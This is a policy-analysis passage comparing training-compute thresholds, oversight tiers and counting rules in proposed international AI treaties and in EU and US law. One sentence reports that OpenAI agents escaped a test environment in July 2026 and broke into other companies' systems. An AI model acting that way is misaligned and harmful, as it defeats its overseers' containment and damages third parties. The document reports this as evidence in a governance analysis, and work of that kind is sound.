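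This approach is based on the danger itself, but the duties in RT-2 and RT-3 start before training, and a model's traits become clear only afterwards. A developer would have to predict the tier, and would have an incentive to predict a low one. The compute cap avoids this problem.

Aguirre's text is ambiguous about whether the cap covers all models or only those with all three traits, because it applies RT-4 to any model that "also exceeds" the limits. The cap seems to cover all models, since the same appendixes describe a first step in which the US government asks companies to stop every new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, with no exemption for narrow models.

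That first step would be a national request to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government could withdraw it if other countries refused to follow. Within about a year, American law would also require companies to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten give 10²⁵ as Aguirre's oversight threshold, but in the appendixes it applies to this American stage. The later international agreement might set standards for runs above some level below the cap, but Keep the Future Human does not specify that level.

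A third boundary concerns liability. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would have to pay for any harm the systems cause, even if nobody was careless, unless they stayed below a compute threshold. This threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps, or at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training. Aguirre's plan has several numerical thresholds in addition to its five risk tiers, and some would apply to developers before any treaty existed.

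### Drafts with a single threshold

Al Ramiah and colleagues write that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ FLOP as "an initial ceiling". It is unclear whether they would ban runs above it, because they add that crossing such a ceiling would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the ceiling as a prohibition. A ban is the more likely meaning, because Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and the Compute Pause Button is meant to stop runs above a threshold.

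The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would set a single compute threshold, though the abstract doesn't give a number for it. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. The network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. There is no fixed ceiling, so even a very large run could go ahead if the audits went well.

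This arrangement would be much harder for auditors than a fixed prohibition, because they would need to recognise an unacceptable risk in time, using evaluations that are still unreliable. But the treaty would not forbid a safe model merely for being large. Scholefield and colleagues also mention other proposals with a single main threshold, including Trager and colleagues' at 10²⁴ FLOP and PauseAI's at 10²⁵ FLOP.

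### The tier for a joint international laboratory

Some drafts would let an international laboratory train models that they forbid to everyone else. The clearest case is Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), whose thresholds Scholefield and colleagues report. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also study AI safety and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

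Miotti and Wasil proposed a similar body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in a separate 2023 policy paper. Only MAGIC would be allowed to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which their treaty bans training. Scholefield and colleagues report no upper limit for MAGIC. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues uses the same arrangement without numbers. A joint laboratory would develop systems whose risk is more than "tolerable", and nobody could develop systems with an "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls existed.

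The open letter *Urging an international AI treaty* calls for compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve. It also calls for a "CERN for AI Safety", a joint laboratory that would pool money and expertise, named after the European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund together. The main attraction of a joint laboratory is that it would have no rival if the treaty held, and so no reason to hurry. It would also give members something in return for stopping their own largest projects.

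Miotti and Wasil left MAGIC out of their treaty. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, the forum post that announced the treaty, thought they should keep it out. The case for a compute cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If so, the commenter argued, "it does not matter who is building it", because an international laboratory would be as likely to lose control as a company or an army.

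The commenter also saw a dilemma in choosing the threshold. Countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects if it is low enough to exceed safely, but if it is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the laboratory should not exceed it either. The commenter added that people can accept that a limit is too dangerous for anyone to exceed, but will find it harder to accept that a more responsible group may exceed it and keep control of the result.

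Miotti and Wasil's treaty calls for an international agency that would research powerful AI to learn how to control it. The agency could lift the Moratorium Threshold, the treaty's cap on training compute, only after acquiring "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty does not say whether the agency may train models above the cap while it looks for that evidence. If it may, it could build very powerful models before knowing how to control them. If not, it must learn how to control such models by studying weaker ones, and may never find evidence strong enough to justify lifting the cap.

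Bilge's upper limit offers another answer to the objection. A laboratory that has to stop at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can explore only a limited range beyond what companies may do. It could move through that range in small steps and test each model before training a larger one, which a company in a race has little time to do. This weakens the commenter's dilemma, which treats the threshold as a sharp line between safe and dangerous models. Drafters choose a low threshold because they do not know where the danger starts, and a cautious laboratory might learn more about that. Someone would still have to judge whether the steps were small enough, and a mistake might be irreversible.

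Scher and colleagues largely share the commenter's view. They mention a joint global project as one possible way to avoid a race, but reject the alternatives to a halt because, they say, nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They do list "a globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting their agreement's restrictions, along with a field of alignment research that has years of success behind it. Bilge's treaty would use the laboratory to find out how to build AI safely, whereas the project in the MIRI draft would come after people had largely found out.

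A joint laboratory would remove much of the danger if it comes mainly from haste, secrecy and theft. But making the laboratory international doesn't protect against ignorance, so if that is the main source of danger, the commenter is right that an exemption undermines the reason for the ban.

### Three training runs compared

Three hypothetical training runs illustrate the scale of these numbers, assuming H100s run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The smallest uses 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and would take sixteen H100s about nine days. The second uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model of 14 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, and would take a thousand H100s about two weeks. The largest uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about fifteen times as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V3, and would take 20,000 H100s about ten weeks.

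The table lists each draft's thresholds in FLOP and shows how the draft would treat the three runs, assuming that each run trains a new model and has no special exemption.

| Draft | Oversight above | Prohibition above | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | Regulated | Regulated | Prohibited |
| Bilge's TAISC | 10²³ (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Free | Joint laboratory only | Prohibited |
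| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Free | Free | Licence |
| Aguirre's plan | 10²⁵ (US registration) | 10²⁷ | Depends on the model's traits | Depends on the model's traits | Registration, plus duties that depend on traits |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Free | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ | Free | Free | Prohibited |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | One threshold | No fixed level | Audits if above the threshold | Audits if above the threshold | Audits if above the threshold |

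Every draft allows the smallest run, and only Miotti and Wasil's treaty would regulate it because of its size. A university group or a small company could do such a run, so this treaty would bring many more developers under supervision than the others. The MIRI draft sets the boundary at twice this size, partly so that hobbyists don't cross it by accident.

The drafts split more evenly on the middle run. *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's plan and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would let a company proceed without any compute-based duty. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would require the company to satisfy a regulator, and the MIRI draft would require it to persuade both American and Chinese inspectors. TAISC would bar the company from doing the run and leave the work to the joint laboratory.

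Under the MIRI draft, whether a run is legal also depends on what the company is training. Using the same 5 × 10²³ FLOP to improve a model from before the agreement would be illegal, because the limit for post-training is 10²³ FLOP. Under Aguirre's plan, the model's traits could matter more than its size. A program that only sorts images would need no permission, but the company would have to submit a safety plan before training a general, expert and autonomous system, even with far less compute than the middle run.

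Four of the drafts prohibit the largest run, if Al Ramiah and colleagues' figure is a ban. *A Narrow Path* would license it, and Aguirre's plan would require the developer to register it. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in these two plans is about 300 times DeepSeek-V3's training compute, so companies could still build much larger models. A cap of 10²⁴ is less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's total and would prohibit training runs of a size that several developers have already completed.

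The caps differ partly because the drafters want them to achieve different things. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence and chose a low cap to leave a margin for better algorithms. Aguirre wants to prevent the most dangerous systems while letting developers continue with less dangerous ones. He uses the risk tiers to separate the two, so his high cap is a last barrier behind other rules. *A Narrow Path* also has other rules, but so does the MIRI draft, which combines a low cap with restrictions on chips and research.

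Which draft is stricter depends on who is training the model as well as on the prohibition threshold. TAISC permits runs up to 25 times larger than the MIRI draft does, but only in one laboratory. For a private company, TAISC's effective limit is 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's. A government that expected to have strong influence over the laboratory might prefer TAISC, while its companies would probably prefer the MIRI draft.

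The drafts disagree most about a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which falls between the second and third examples. Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the MIRI draft would ban it, and TAISC would allow only the joint laboratory to do it. *A Narrow Path* and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would not restrict it, and Aguirre's plan would impose no duty based on its size.

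## How the tier boundaries are justified by existing models

Nobody can calculate how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, so drafters look at existing models. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, which it released in January 2025 for anyone to download. People around the world have used it since then without causing a catastrophe. Drafters can therefore treat 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP as safe with the training methods of the time, and set the prohibition threshold at or below it.

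This anchoring argument gives only a lower bound. R1's record suggests that a catastrophic model would need more compute than R1 did, but it doesn't show how much more, so drafters who accept the same evidence can still choose very different thresholds.

### Where the anchoring argument can fail

Four assumptions connect a harmless model to a safe threshold:

- The estimate of the model's training compute is roughly right.
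- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and has not simply failed to cause one yet.
- No other developer could have used the same compute to train something dangerous.
- Methods will not improve much while the threshold stays where it is.

DeepSeek published the number of parameters and training tokens for V3, the model underlying R1, so outsiders can calculate its training compute fairly accurately. Most leading companies publish neither number. A treaty drafter who bases a threshold on one of their models has to rely on an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

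A clean record is also weak evidence of what a model can do. MIRI points out that test results carry over poorly to the real world and that testers often fail to draw out a model's full abilities. By late 2025, AI companies were saying they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Because this was not a catastrophe, a drafter looking only for catastrophes would still count the models involved as safe anchors. The assumption of safety is better supported for R1, which is smaller and which people have had nearly two years to misuse.

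One model shows only what one developer did with its compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. If they are right, Grok 4's good behaviour is weak evidence of what a rival could build with as much compute. The 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues counted in mid-2025 are better evidence, because many developers made them using different methods. But most of those developers presumably wanted a useful general model, and a group trying to build a weapon might produce something more dangerous with the same compute.

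The most predictable way for the argument to fail is that methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. A threshold that is safe when drafters choose it will therefore allow more capable models the following year, unless states also stop the research that improves methods or keep lowering the threshold.

### The MIRI team's reasoning

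The MIRI team has explained why its draft requires approval above 10²² FLOP and bans training above 10²⁴. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophe. A threshold that is too low would waste a great deal of value, and one that is too high would be very dangerous. The team says nobody knows how high is too high, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or even an automated AI researcher.

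According to MIRI, scaling laws do not reveal the amount of training compute at which superintelligence begins. These laws relate training compute to a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A developer can train several small models, plot their losses and extrapolate to a large one. But loss does not directly measure abilities, so a forecaster has to connect it to test scores and then connect the scores to real abilities, which is notoriously difficult. The extrapolation also assumes that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. Forecasts might become more reliable once a treaty had stopped those improvements, but negotiators need the numbers before then.

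The team therefore relies on existing models. In 2025 it believed that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the ban far below them as a precaution. Its reference points are DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and released for anyone to download. A training run at the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

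The size of this margin depends on which model is used for comparison. Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025, used about 500 times as much compute as the MIRI draft would allow, whereas R1 used only four times as much. The smaller ratio is the better guide because MIRI classes R1 as near the frontier despite its smaller training run. If DeepSeek could get close to the best models with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, most of the 500-fold gap offers no protection.

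If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match R1 after about fifteen months. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after its proposal, and thinks recent progress has been much faster than that. So developers could probably train a new model as capable as R1 legally by the time the agreement began, or soon afterwards. MIRI can accept this because it does not consider R1 dangerous. The draft's restrictions on research would then have to keep methods from improving much further, but a single invention could improve them severalfold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

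The team describes each threshold as a bet. With the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the world would be betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would probably compare the code of every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP with a list of approved methods, which should keep newer methods out. Below 10²² FLOP there would be no inspectors, so a developer could use methods from illegal research, and the bet is that even these would not be enough to train a superintelligence. This explains why the oversight threshold is so much lower than the ban. To match R1 with 10²² FLOP, a developer would need methods 400 times as efficient as DeepSeek's, or five to six years of progress at a threefold gain per year.

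MIRI argues for caution because frontier models seemed close to some dangerous capabilities in 2025 and OpenAI had announced plans for a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". MIRI also argues that if many people had access to such a system, inspectors would find it much harder to verify that nobody was doing forbidden research. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The comparison works only if there is a cliff and stopping does much less harm than going over it. Amodei would object that braking is also dangerous, because he thinks a halt might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

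MIRI also considered aiming to prevent any model from surpassing those that already exist. People who worry about unemployment might prefer this, since even small improvements could eliminate jobs. MIRI itself aims only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, which it hopes are well above the current frontier. Because it does not know how far above, it recommends staying below the frontier.

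Inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP more easily than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴, which favours setting the ban at a higher threshold. The team gave this little weight, noting that sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes they run at full rated speed, but at a more realistic 40 per cent they would need about five years.

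The oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough not to affect hobbyists and ordinary users. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need nearly ten months to reach it. Even a powerful gaming computer, which is several times slower, would need years.

A commenter on the MIRI post thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could do that in little more than a day, so states could not realistically enforce a limit that low. The commenter concluded that any plan should avoid needing one. This is a fair criticism of choosing thresholds from safety analysis alone. If the dangerous amount of compute is below what inspectors can detect, lowering the threshold achieves nothing, and the treaty has to depend on its limits on research.

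### Estimating compute that companies do not disclose

Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development. When a developer reveals the number of parameters and training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B, the institute can calculate compute with the standard formula. It estimated GPT-4's compute from what was known about the hardware and the length of the training run. Sometimes it has only a rough statement of the training cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

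If even this is missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across all the tests. Because recent models get better scores from the same compute, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which also do a lot of computing while they answer.

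Epoch AI checked the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5. DeepSeek-V2's true total was 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of the ban in the MIRI draft, but the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. For Qwen-2.5 72B it gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ instead of 7.9 × 10²⁴, wrongly placing the model above the European Union's threshold. Errors of this size matter mainly near a boundary, since most of the thresholds in the treaty drafts are at least ten times apart.

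Another drawback of compute estimates based on test scores is that they assume compute and capability go together, so they can't provide independent evidence of how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute will be. To justify a tier boundary, drafters need models whose compute was estimated from parameters, training tokens or hardware.

The table lists estimates for some well-known models and the prohibition thresholds that each would exceed if a developer trained it from scratch under a treaty.

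| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of figure | Prohibition thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10²¹ | Bhatia | None |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Bhatia | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and tokens | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ |
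| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Epoch AI | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nearly 10²⁷ | Bhatia | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, comes from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article. Bhatia warns that the numbers are estimates because the big companies do not publish details of their training. The article's figure for GPT-4 matches Epoch AI's, so the two figures may come from the same source.

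If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, the largest known training run has only about doubled in size since xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have usually grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would have gone from Grok 3's level to more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026. Grok 3 may have been unusually large for its time, and companies may have trained bigger models that outsiders don't know about. Another possible reason, given by Transformer, is that laboratories have spent much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods. Such experiments make an existing model's training compute a weaker basis for a tier boundary, because they make later models more capable without making any single training run larger.

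### What the numbers in other drafts suggest

In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit MIRI chose two years later. This is slightly less compute than was used to train either GPT-3.5, a version of which became the first ChatGPT, or R1, a far more capable reasoning model. A drafter could therefore have justified the limit by citing GPT-3.5 in 2023 and R1 in 2025. Miotti and Wasil's oversight threshold of 10²¹ FLOP is lower than the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, so they did not intend to supervise only models that seemed worrying at the time.

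TAISC's upper limit, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, may well be based on GPT-4's training compute. It is 19 per cent above Epoch AI's estimate for that model, and most other drafts use round powers of ten, so Bilge probably had a particular model or calculation in mind. The dates also fit, because Miotti and Wasil credited Bilge's treaty in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. The limit would let the joint laboratory train a model with as much compute as GPT-4 but little more. The match could still be a coincidence, because the estimate for GPT-4 is rough. Nobody supposes that Bilge used ByteDance's Doubao-pro, a Chinese model, yet its estimate is exactly 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

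The ban at 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's plan is about twice Grok 3's total training compute. In early 2025 it would have capped training runs at roughly one doubling above the frontier. OpenAI has since used up nearly all of that room, and may already have passed the cap if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is even slightly too low. Unlike the threshold in the MIRI draft, this one allows developers to go beyond any model with a safety record, so the anchoring argument cannot support it.

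Al Ramiah and colleagues took 10²⁵ FLOP from earlier regulatory proposals, where they found it was often cited. European law also uses this number. A familiar number may be easier to negotiate, but familiarity is not evidence that it is safe.

### Domestic thresholds and the political objection

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about half of GPT-4's training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use the same threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule, did too. Biden's order probably applied to no existing model when he signed it, since the first model that Epoch AI believes passed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025.

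Treaty drafts often set lower thresholds than domestic laws because the thresholds serve a different purpose. Domestic laws use compute to identify developers who must assess risks, report incidents or publish their safety plans. If the threshold is somewhat too high, some developers avoid these duties, but regulators can lower it later. A treaty's prohibition threshold that is too high may let someone lawfully train a model that nobody can control, and lowering it afterwards would not undo the harm. Drafters who take this risk seriously leave a margin for better training methods and for the years that negotiations take.

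Legislators also have reasons unrelated to safety to set higher thresholds. A high threshold spares small companies and limits the number of developers who lobby against the law. A commenter on the MIRI post suspected that political feasibility, rather than safety analysis, had determined the existing thresholds. The team replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis and hoped current regulators would find it useful.

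The same reader warned that politicians might be unwilling to consider a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, since current law does not class models trained with that much compute as frontier models. A company in California can now train a model with fifty times as much compute without reaching the threshold in SB 53, but the same training run would violate the international agreement in the MIRI draft.

This objection is hard to dispute as a forecast for the next few years, since no government has capped training compute at any level. But a higher limit would not solve the problem for drafters who want a halt. A ban at 10²⁶ FLOP would still outlaw same-sized successors to Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the companies that make such models have the most money and political influence. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would add a larger group of opponents, including start-ups, universities and countries with modest AI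 industries, that can afford a million-dollar training run.

The reader also thought the politics might shift in MIRI's favour. The European Union has been simplifying its digital rules, and an executive order by President Trump has undermined SB 53. People who see regulators retreat from their own thresholds may decide that they don't know what they are doing and that a stricter halt is safer in the meantime. Voters could equally conclude that compute thresholds were a mistake.

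### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. The table combines 2025 counts with two sets of forecasts that assume no treaty takes effect.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | At least 324 | None given |
| 10²⁴ | 50 to 100 | None given |
| 10²⁵ | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
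| 10²⁶ | A few | About 30 by the start of 2027; 45 to 148 by the end of 2028; 235 by 2030 |

The forecasts for 2028 are from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the others are from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI projected the size of the largest run each year, the number of notable models, and how compute is spread among them. Its forecast for 2027 ranges from 10 to 80 models, depending mainly on investment and on how many developers keep up with the leader. Its forecast for 2030 ranges from 61 to 528.

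These projections count only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations. They also count V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. They miss many models far below the frontier. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP were notable. A regulator who had to deal with every model and every significant modification of one would face a much longer list.

Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a fixed compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far rises automatically. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a small team could examine properly.

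A relative threshold has serious drawbacks for a treaty. It rises as the largest training runs grow, but a threshold meant to hold danger constant has to fall as methods improve. A model that drops out of the top tenfold band is no safer than before, and a later developer can match it with less compute. The largest model also sets the boundary for everyone else, so a company could free its smaller rivals from oversight by completing a bigger run.

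Setting a tenfold band below the largest training run also requires knowing how much compute that run used. If that run was Grok 4, the band would start at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and include GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it was GPT-6 Astra, the band would start near 10²⁶ FLOP and exclude GPT-4.5. A fixed threshold avoids this uncertainty because a developer can compare its planned run with a published number.

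A treaty ban would also stop the growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold, which makes such thresholds hard to manage, apart from violations and authorised exceptions. Inspectors' work would shift to the runs between the two thresholds, each of which they would have to approve and monitor. The counts for mid-2025 imply that at least 220 models already lay between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper half of the MIRI draft's monitored tier on a logarithmic scale. Developers had produced these over several years, when they were free to train larger models instead. Under the ban, many of those developers would probably move down into this tier.

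## What counts towards a model's training compute

The standard formula gives the compute of a single training run. Most finished models also took compute for other work, such as pilot runs, generating text with other models, reinforcement learning and later updates. A treaty has to specify which of these to count, and the choice can change a model's total several hundredfold.

### Counting runs or counting histories

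The MIRI draft counts compute by training run, which Scher and colleagues define as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters through gradient-based or other search or learning methods. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by competing against itself) and large searches for good training settings, if those searches update parameters. Work done before a run, such as generating training text with another model, doesn't count towards the total because it doesn't optimise parameters.

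The appendixes to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human define a model's training compute as all the arithmetic in its "compute causal graph". The graph contains every digital computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different. Whoever does the counting must include a computation unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect. If another model wrote some of the training data, the count continues back through that model's training and the data behind it, and stops only where a person made a significant change to the material.

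For a model trained on human-written text, this count matches the figure developers usually report. For a fine-tuned model, it includes the compute used for the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger one, it includes the compute used to train the larger model as well as the distilled model's own.

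This rule causes problems for models trained on web text, because chatbots now write much of that text. Under a literal reading, a single unedited GPT-4 answer in a model's training data would add all of GPT-4's training compute, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to the model's total. Aguirre's plan requires registration at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small university model trained on recent web pages would have to register. Aguirre presents the definition as the "ground truth" and expects regulators to use approximations, but offers none for this case and doesn't define a significant change.

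*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) also proposes counting everything that contributed to the finished system, except resources that already exist and are free for anyone to use. Records of where these resources came from are unreliable, and everybody can already build on them. This exemption would make a causal count workable for web text.

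### A small model taught by a large one

Suppose a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. Training the student takes 10²³ FLOP, and training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These totals would fit a student with 8 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens and a teacher with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion. If the teacher generated all of the student's training data, it used about two operations per parameter for each token, for a total of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the data took sixteen times as much compute as training the student on it.

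The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the EU's AI Act, set a counting rule that falls between the MIRI draft's and Aguirre's. To decide whether a model has passed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer must include the compute used to generate synthetic data (data written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute used to generate samples that the developer discarded, but not compute used to train the model that generated the data.

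| Rule | What it counts | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Student's training | 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| Aguirre's plan | Student's training, data generation and teacher's training | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Registration; below the cap of 10²⁷ |
| EU, private data, all of it used | Student's training and data generation | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Below the systemic-risk threshold |
| EU, private data, one sample in ten used | Student's training and data generation, including discarded samples | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Above the systemic-risk threshold |
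| EU, public data | Student's training | 10²³ | Below the systemic-risk threshold |

If the MIRI draft kept its thresholds but adopted Aguirre's counting rule, the student model would be illegal, because its total would be about fifty times the prohibition threshold. Drafters therefore can't combine a threshold from one proposal with a counting rule from another. MIRI set its thresholds using conventional estimates, such as 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which don't count the compute of any teacher models.

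The MIRI draft has no rule on distillation, but other provisions affect it. Because the student's training run is above 10²² FLOP, the developer must hand over all the training code and give the treaty's technical staff access to all the training data before starting. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the draft's definition of methods includes data generation. American and Chinese inspectors could therefore find out about the teacher and refuse permission, but they would not have to. If the run were below 10²² FLOP, they would not have this chance to review it. The draft also lets people keep running existing models, so the teacher could lawfully generate the data in a monitored data centre, where inspectors would see it as permitted inference.

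This gap is less serious when distillation only trains a student to imitate its teacher. The student usually stays weaker than the teacher, so distillation spreads existing abilities without advancing the frontier, and the MIRI draft is mainly meant to stop the frontier from advancing. The gap matters more when a developer has a model generate many answers and trains the student only on those that an automatic check confirms as correct, because the student may then surpass its teacher. Aguirre's rule covers this case but overstates the student's power in ordinary distillation. Under this rule, a tiny model taught by one at the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would itself exceed the cap, even if it could do very little.

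Casper and colleagues regard distillation as the most important loophole in narrow counting rules. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million training budget leaves out the cost of training R1, a model whose outputs DeepSeek used to produce V3. They favoured the Commission's draft guidelines, which they read as counting the teacher model's training, but the final guidelines explicitly exclude it.

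The EU's exemption for public data creates another loophole. In the example where the developer uses one sample in ten, publishing the data would cut the total from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP. The Commission exempts public data because synthetic text on the web may be indistinguishable from other text. But a developer knows which data it generated itself. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting any data that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

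### The limit on post-training

A treaty that counts each training run separately needs a special rule for models that already exist. Without one, a company could take a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the treaty and add 9 × 10²³ FLOP of new training, which is just within the MIRI draft's general limit. The resulting model could be more capable than any that existed when the treaty began.

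Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. States can't stop people from using the 50 to 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which have public parameters, but Scher and colleagues think states can prevent large modifications to them. Under the draft, any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer can't avoid the lower limit by calling the work a continuation of pre-training.

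Turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 probably took several times as much compute as the limit would allow. Estimates of the two models' training compute differ by about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but they are too imprecise for that difference to be reliable.

The same limit permits much less additional training on larger models. It would let a developer train an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens, but Llama 3.1-405B on only 41 billion more. This suits the draft's purpose, because the largest existing models would generally be the most dangerous to improve.

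The European rule for modified models uses a proportion instead. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission chose a proportion because larger models take more compute to train on the same amount of data, and because it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models.

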